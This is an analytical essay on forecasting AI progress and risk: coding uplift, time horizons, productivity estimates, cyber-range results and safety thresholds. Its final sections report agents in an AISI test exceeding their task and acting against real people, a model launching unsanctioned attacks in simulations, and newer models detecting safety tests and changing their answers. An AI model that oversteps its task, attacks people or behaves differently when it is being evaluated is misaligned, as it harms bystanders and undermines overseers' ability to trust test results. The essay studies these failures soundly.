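Workers' own estimates are quick to collect and have no upper limit, but the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Revenue has fewer serious faults than most of the other metrics.

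### From time horizons to coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has publicly changed its main metric, so its work helps show how these forecasts are built. In its best-known work, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

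In much of its later work, the group tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to do this by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length of task that an automated coder should manage, but nobody knows what that length is. Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. An automated coder would then arrive in mid-2027 if it needs a horizon of one working month, in mid-2028 if it needs a working year, and in mid-2030 if it needs a century of work.

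The century figure may be less absurd than it sounds, because very long tasks may not be much harder than fairly long ones. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a year-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can work on in parallel. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly could take two months.

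Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these as reasons to look for something better: it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how much the trend should speed up. Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u$, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, and uplift minus 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

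$$d \times \log_2\frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were $u = 2$, $d = 5$ and $U = 20$, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Here the threshold matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. What matters now is how much AI helps today:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Automated coder arrives |
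|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |

All of these inputs had some support. The 1.04 comes from the new recruits in METR's second trial, and the 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. In those surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The August update lengthens that to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos was above the company's usual trend. The new method therefore relies on an uncertain measurement of today's uplift instead of an unknown threshold. This is an improvement because better studies can make the measurement more certain, but no study can measure the threshold before anyone has reached it.

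Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the arrival of an automated coder. But Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if a different person had chosen them for each. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

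### The November update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive set of model results had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

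The update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

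They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
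| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Under the straight-line method, the date moves closer if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and stays there, whether or not AI caused the recent acceleration. The full model gives an earlier date because it lets automation speed up further automation. The date moved later again when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which ruled out many of the fastest simulations.

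These methods don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data, and METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on the forecasters. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. When a rough measurement contradicts a confident forecast, some of the surprise should count against the measurement. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting a result like this if the speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it was smaller. Someone who had started at 4% should then move to

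$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.7}{0.04 \times 0.7 + 0.96 \times 0.15} \approx 16\%$$

Someone who started at 20% should move to 54%, so the update is reasonable mainly for people who hadn't trusted the old model much. That seems to describe its creators, who now treat the model as wrong and list possible reasons.

Estimates of uplift are also unstable. In August, uplift was much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most other measures were. By November, METR's report implied an AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Three months of progress can't explain the whole change, so much of it must come from better information or measurement error.

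Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other forecasters who changed their dates in response to the same report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also notes that many sceptics remain. The forecasters who changed their dates were all responding to one assessment of one company, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that assessment.

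### Acemoglu's calculation

Economists who forecast productivity usually start from tasks instead of capabilities. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings on individual tasks to the output of the whole economy. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more from the same resources. The total gain is therefore

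$$\text{share of the economy's tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years. Together these give 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he averages the results of two early studies, of writing and customer support, and gets 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving on them is 14.4%. Productivity then rises by

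$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.66\%$$

over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. He lowers this to under 0.53% because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Acemoglu's inputs were reasonable for 2024, but AI now completes much more work. Under the earlier formula for checking and rework, if specifying a task and verifying the result take a quarter as long as doing it by hand, the labour saving is the completion rate minus 25 percentage points. Acemoglu's 27% saving therefore corresponds to a completion rate of 52%.

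| Scenario | Tasks AI could help with | Share of those where firms use it | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Completion rate rises to 80% | 19.9% | 23% | 55% | 1.3% |
| Completion rate rises to 100% | 19.9% | 23% | 75% | 1.8% |
| 80% completion, and firms use AI for half of these tasks | 19.9% | 50% | 55% | 2.9% |
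| The same, and AI could help with twice as many tasks | 40% | 50% | 55% | 5.9% |

Raising the completion rate to 100% less than triples the estimate. Reaching 5.9% also requires firms to use AI for many more tasks. Benchmarks provide some evidence about how many tasks AI could help with but almost none about how quickly firms will use it for them. In practice, the completion rate affects how many tasks firms use AI for, because an agent that completes only 20% of its attempts at a task isn't worth using for it, while one that completes 60% may be.

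Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework to a wider range of occupations and projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. Both forecast periods end years from now, and normal swings in productivity growth are large enough to hide the difference between the two forecasts.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, especially research. If AI helps people discover new products and methods faster, productivity could grow faster every year instead of rising once. This is a strong objection to using 0.66% to forecast AI's total effect. The method is still useful for estimating what firms save by doing existing work more cheaply, and anyone who expects far larger gains from such savings should be able to say which input is too low.

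### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ajeya Cotra has made some of the easiest forecasts to check. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave these medians in January for the end of 2026:

| Quantity | Value when she forecast it | Median for the end of 2026 | Her 20–80% range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About a working week (November) |
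| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None given | 174 (November) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | Depends on December's revenue |

By 5 March, Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The actual figure will probably fall between the two forecasts.

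Nearly all of the error in Cotra's January forecast came from her choice of doubling time. A time horizon of 4.8 hours in late November 2025 grows to about 20 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, and to almost 60 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. Cotra had seen signs that the recent trend was faster than the long-run rate but raised her forecast only slightly.

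The error looks smaller in months than in hours. Going from 24 hours to 40 takes less than three months at the recent rate. Cotra's forecast for the capability index was also too low, by about four months of progress at the old rate. Neither comparison is exact, because METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmarks have both changed since January. Still, an error of three or four months over a year is respectable for simple extrapolation.

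It doesn't show whether the metrics forecast anything other than their own future values, though. In December 2024, Cotra overestimated the next year's progress on almost every benchmark in a survey and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected their annualised revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Forecasters are more often criticised for exaggerating AI's usefulness. However, her starting figure may have been too low. One of her friends thought $6.4 billion was more accurate, and the growth she expected would have raised that to $24 billion.

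The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, something forecast to take 20 months would take about 27, so an error of this size is modest over two years.

The group's forecast dates have changed much more than its grades. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November's update brought the dates for research automation almost back to those of the original scenario. To its credit, the group published every change,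 but anyone who planned a five-year project around its median would have had to revise the plan twice.

Some revisions have been towards later dates. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that a horizon of eight hours by then had seemed plausible. Horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but too slow to reach eight hours. Later, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks now seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, rather than about four times as long, as previously expected. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, they are shorter than on METR's suite. Accurately forecasting time horizons on METR's suite therefore isn't enough to forecast what agents will do at work.

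Published forecasts of the Remote Labor Index are hard to find, so it is hard to judge how surprising its rise to 41.3% was. Such forecasts would be useful because the Remote Labor Index measures something much closer to paid work than the other index or the time horizon does.

### What customers pay for

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A customer who keeps paying for an agent usually finds it worth the money, even with the checking, rework and failed attempts involved. Competition from free models should keep prices below the value customers get.

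Combined revenue at the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. If that rate held all year, Cotra's three companies would finish 2026 at about $244 billion, more than twice her median forecast.

An acceleration like this can happen even if no company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company has revenue of $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another has $5 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd thought this explained much of the acceleration, as Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

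Revenue has other weaknesses as a measure of finished work. It can overstate the work because companies often pay for an agent's computing even when the agent fails, and they pay for experiments they later abandon. It can understate the work when prices fall. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy ten times as many, revenue stays flat while the amount of work grows tenfold. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company can sell, so a shortage of chips can look like a lack of demand.

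The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of its inputs. According to its August update, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. This is one of the few direct links between a headline capability metric and revenue, and it suggests that the index measures something relevant to customers. But two steadily rising quantities will always appear closely related, so the link still has to be tested in a period when capability growth speeds up or slows down.

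Extrapolating revenue too far gives strange results. The group's December 2025 model started with revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is close to the world's current annual output. Either growth slows long before then or the economy changes so much that a dollar of revenue no longer means the same thing.

### The main positions and their replies

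Forecasters who expect near-term research automation give most weight to capability trends and to the speed-up inside labs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society. These views are mostly about different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals and tax offices took another decade to change.

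They do conflict over research itself. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they argue that most tests of it use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that the gap between these tasks and open-ended ones is growing. In their own CRUX evaluations, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. If open-ended work stays this hard for AI, labs will still need human researchers.

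The best reply from the other side is that Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace anyway, with models that are poor at open-ended work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the same point against economists who think a shortage of computing power for experiments will stop extra labour from helping. In a strict version of that view, research effort is the harmonic mean of labour, $L$, and computing power, $C$:

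$$\frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}$$

When labour and computing power are both 1, effort is 1. If computing power stays at 1, effort can't rise above 2 however much labour AI adds. Cotra calculates that better methods must now be arriving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, so if METR is right about the pace and its cause, this version, with its ceiling of 2, is wrong. A weaker bottleneck with a ceiling of 4 would still fit. Davidson considers later bottlenecks of that sort plausible, and so treats the report as strong evidence that research automation is near but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

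Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case on the wider economy. A drug designed by a superhuman researcher would still have to go through trials. But they don't treat such delays as fixed, and they want to know whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster. Forecasting economic effects from their view therefore requires predicting reforms as well as technology. Their four theses also give no dates to check later.

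Lewis extends the objection to the spacing of Epoch AI's index to every scale of AI capability, arguing that none has meaningful units, which is a problem for both sides. The time horizon curves sharply upwards while Epoch AI's index rises in a fairly straight line, but Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If hours were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but this may not confirm that it did. Designers choose benchmarks that separate the models available at the time, so a change in test design could have affected both measures.

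Uplift and revenue have units, so forecasting with them instead of time horizons avoids part of Lewis's criticism. An uplift of 2 means doing the same work in half the time, and revenue is measured in dollars. But METR's twofold estimate still depends on a capability index, and one of the November methods extrapolates the uplift gained per index point. Stretching the top of that index would change the date that method gives.

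Lewis's argument also casts doubt on the claim that the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is growing. If agents' success rises from 50% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 1% to 10% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 49 to 80 percentage points. But the ratio between the two success rates falls from 50 to 9. Kapoor and colleagues can avoid this problem by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether reviewers accept an agent's paper, and watching for the year when the answer changes.

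Lewis accepts that the order of models mostly holds, and a forecaster can predict a lot from order and dates. If customers started to trust agents with bookkeeping once models passed a certain score, the forecaster only needs that relation between score and trust to hold for the next model too, whether or not the score was "twice" an earlier one.

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat people on the day-long research tasks in METR's RE-Bench, as many expected that by 2027 anyway. If AI did better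 than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' stayed at about 20%.

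## Which metrics suit forecasts of risk

An employer needs to know how often an agent finishes a job, but that rate can be a poor measure of danger. Someone forecasting serious harm needs to know whether an agent could cause it at all, because one success in many attempts may be enough.

### One success in fifty attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time. In the billing example, the engineer would spend an average of 4.8 hours with this agent on a job that takes four by hand, and would soon stop using it. But if somebody can make 50 independent attempts and needs only one to work, the chance of at least one success is

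$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% makes no practical difference to the engineer, who is better off working by hand either way. But for somebody who has 50 attempts and needs only one to work, the same rise makes success likely when it was previously unlikely.

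Several of the steps that slow ordinary work also matter less when someone uses an agent to do harm. That person doesn't need a finance manager's signature or a maintainer's approval, and often finds out at once whether an attempt worked. Even if organisational change sets the pace of AI's economic effects, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, it would slow criminals less because they have little organisation to change.

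Some harm could also happen before a company releases a model, and revenue and adoption surveys contain no information about a model that no customer has used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concerns "rogue deployment", roughly the danger that agents start operating outside the company's control.

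The best result a model can reach matters more for risk than its typical result, and the two can differ widely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It averaged 22 steps but finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

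Evaluators don't always report the same kind of figure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber tests. For another set, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) at least once. The second figure isn't an average success rate, and it would probably rise with more attempts.

Time horizons also depend on the success rate chosen. AISI measures its time horizon for cyber tasks at 80% success, while METR usually uses 50%. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months, and newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

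Nobody can estimate a 5% horizon well, though a risk forecaster might prefer one. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 5% of the time on tasks that take a person about 480 hours. If the model is equally likely to fail at any point in the work, its 5% horizon is 69 hours. Finding out which estimate is closer would require many runs on very long tasks.

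### When more attempts don't help

The 92% figure comes from treating each attempt as an independent 5% chance of success. But an agent could also average 5% by always succeeding against 5% of systems and never against the rest. Fifty attempts on one system would then be no better than one attempt, though the chance of at least one success across 50 randomly chosen systems would still be 92%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who will accept any target much more than one who wants a specific target.

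Real models seem to be somewhere in between, since repeated runs on METR's tasks agreed much more often than independent runs would. Calculations based on average success rates therefore exaggerate the benefit of retrying the same task.

Attempts also stop being independent when somebody reacts to them. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds falls to

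$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95 \times 0.8} \approx 21\%$$

however many attempts they had planned.

A model's best test result may be a poor guide to danger, mainly because attackers face practical obstacles, such as a lack of skill or the risk of getting caught, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. A test without defenders in effect sets the chance of detection to zero. AISI has noted that its cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

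### A secure network with nobody watching it

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of these objections. It simulates a company network with stronger security than the earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

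Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and lists the conditions of the test. They push in different directions:

| Condition | Likely effect on the result as a guide to real danger |
|---|---|
| The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Overstates what users of the public version can do |
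| The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding | Overstates it |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended | Overstates it |
| The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there was less to search but also fewer ways in |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates it |
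| AISI didn't try to establish the upper limit of the models' abilities | Understates it |

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on a network like this one. But the test didn't measure whether they could avoid detection, so they might achieve less against a company with an alert security team.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. At that level, the argument about repeated attempts hardly matters, because the model's typical result is nearly as good as its best. In April, the best model finished an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. A forecaster who dismissed that result as unreliable would have had about seven months before models finished a harder one in every run.

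The choice of statistic also matters for running times. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run, which is what a defender has to prepare for, although an employer should plan around the median.

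Because the safeguards were missing, the result should not be read as a description of the public product. The product's safeguards offer less reassurance about the coming year, because a developer has little control over a model that anyone can download. In AISI's tests, downloadable models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. AISI warned that this might not hold for the larger jumps that followed.

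Defenders have some advantages. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions than the public one for approved security workers. But defenders are also slowed more by their organisations' procedures. A company that learns of a weakness may have to test a repair, schedule it and get it approved, while an attacker needs no approval. The slow organisational change that delays AI's economic benefits could therefore increase its risks. Zero Energy had no defender, so we can't use it to judge which side gains more.

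### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the evidence so far fits the sceptical argument better. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a research note from METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helped beginners do physical laboratory work.

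One trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. They also overestimated the group without AI, so they had underestimated how hard the work was.

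So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the results don't support the large benefit that forecasters had expected.

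The trial is also an example of attempts that aren't independent. Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, and about 94% still didn't complete the core set. Someone who lacks a practical skill, or doesn't recognise that an answer is wrong, will probably have the same problem on the next attempt.

These results are a limited guide to present risk. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. They also suggest that trained people can judge an AI's answers better than novices can, so a small effect on novices doesn't imply a small effect on experts. An average over 77 people is also weak evidence of what the most capable of many thousands could do. On the other hand, the trial left out practical obstacles that someone working alone would face.

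The two fields most likely differ because of who does the work. On the cyber range, the agent acted alone and quickly learned whether each step had worked. In the laboratory, a person had to understand the advice and carry it out by hand, often waiting days for a result. The patients who got little benefit from a chatbot's medical knowledge had a similar problem. Knowledge tests are a weak guide to danger when a person has to do the work, much weaker than agent tests are when the agent can do everything itself.

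### Turning a metric into a threshold

AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they describe dangerous capabilities, choose evidence that should reveal them, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold.

A model can reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability, by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition concerns what a model can do, not how often it succeeds, so it already follows the best-result approach. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, and it tested its safeguards more intensively. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

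A "cannot rule out" standard requires the company to show that its model is safe, and it makes the quality of tests more important. If a model gets nearly full marks on every available test, the company has no evidence left to rule out danger, even if the model is still far from dangerous.

This has already affected Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One threat they cover is AI automating research and development. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. On that evidence alone, which included a small staff survey, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger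 from a large speed-up in AI research short of full automation.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this threat were saturated, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. Its current framework also has a threshold for the speed-up itself. Cotra sets out the two conditions:

- Anthropic's overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
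- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate makes sense, because an unusually slow period before 2025 could otherwise make ordinary progress look like an acceleration. Based on METR's estimate of a rough doubling, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its securities filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

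In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a warning should come before the danger. Crossing the threshold would therefore not prove that catastrophe was imminent, nor does the low risk rating prove that no threshold was near.

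Measurement error makes an exact threshold of 2 hard to use. One of Anthropic's private indicators implied a value of 1.97. If that figure was about as uncertain as METR's later estimate from benchmarks, there was a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public "less than two".

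Thresholds also cover only the harms that a company chooses to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for leaving cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August report. He understands the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company must address them anyway. Given the cyber-range results later that year, his criticism looks right.

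### What incident reports add

Tests measure how a model behaves in a situation the testers designed. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that in a small number of runs they misused it.

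A test score would have recorded only whether the agents completed the task. The incident also showed that they would go beyond their instructions and that the testers' controls didn't stop them in time. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests. It had resumed most of the work by the start of October.

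Incidents can also expose failures in safeguards that people assumed were working. According to the blog commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters, which no measurement of the model's abilities would have found.

The other advantage of incident reports is that they draw on many more runs than tests do. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it, but a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 cases. As with repeated attempts, a rare outcome becomes likely over enough runs, but here nobody has to be trying to cause harm.

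Incident counts are a poor measure of trends in harmful behaviour. If use of an agent grows tenfold and its rate of harmful behaviour halves, the number of incidents still rises fivefold. Better monitoring also raises the count, because a company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may not report all of those. Incident reports would be much more useful to forecasters if they included the number of runs and how closely they were monitored.

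Researchers can turn a problem seen in an incident into a repeatable test. In September, AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned attacks by agents in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. Tests like this measure what a model tends to do, which forecasts of accidents need in addition to measures of what it can do.

### Models that recognise a test

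A model that detects a test of its behaviour may change its answers to suit the evaluators, a problem that metrics based on incidents mostly avoid. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which relays reporting by The Decoder. METR raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary on PulseAugur.

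An invented example shows how much a test result can weaken when a model recognises the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, while an unsafe one passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and every time if it does.

| How often an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
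|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2.4% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 17% |

In the first case, a pass cuts the estimated risk from 20% to 2.4%. In the second, it barely changes it.

A model that recognises a test can hide an ability, but it can't fake breaking into a network, so the successes on Zero Energy are still valid. Failures on such tests are more doubtful, which is another reason to treat capability results as minimums. In tests of behaviour, a pass is weaker evidence than misconduct. Misconduct in a simulation can mislead too, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere.

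More realistic tests should help, since models sometimes recognise a test from inconsistent data or tool responses. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. A model doing real work sees fewer signs that it is being tested, so good behaviour during that work is better evidence than passing a staged test. However, monitoring real work can find a problem only after the model is in use.
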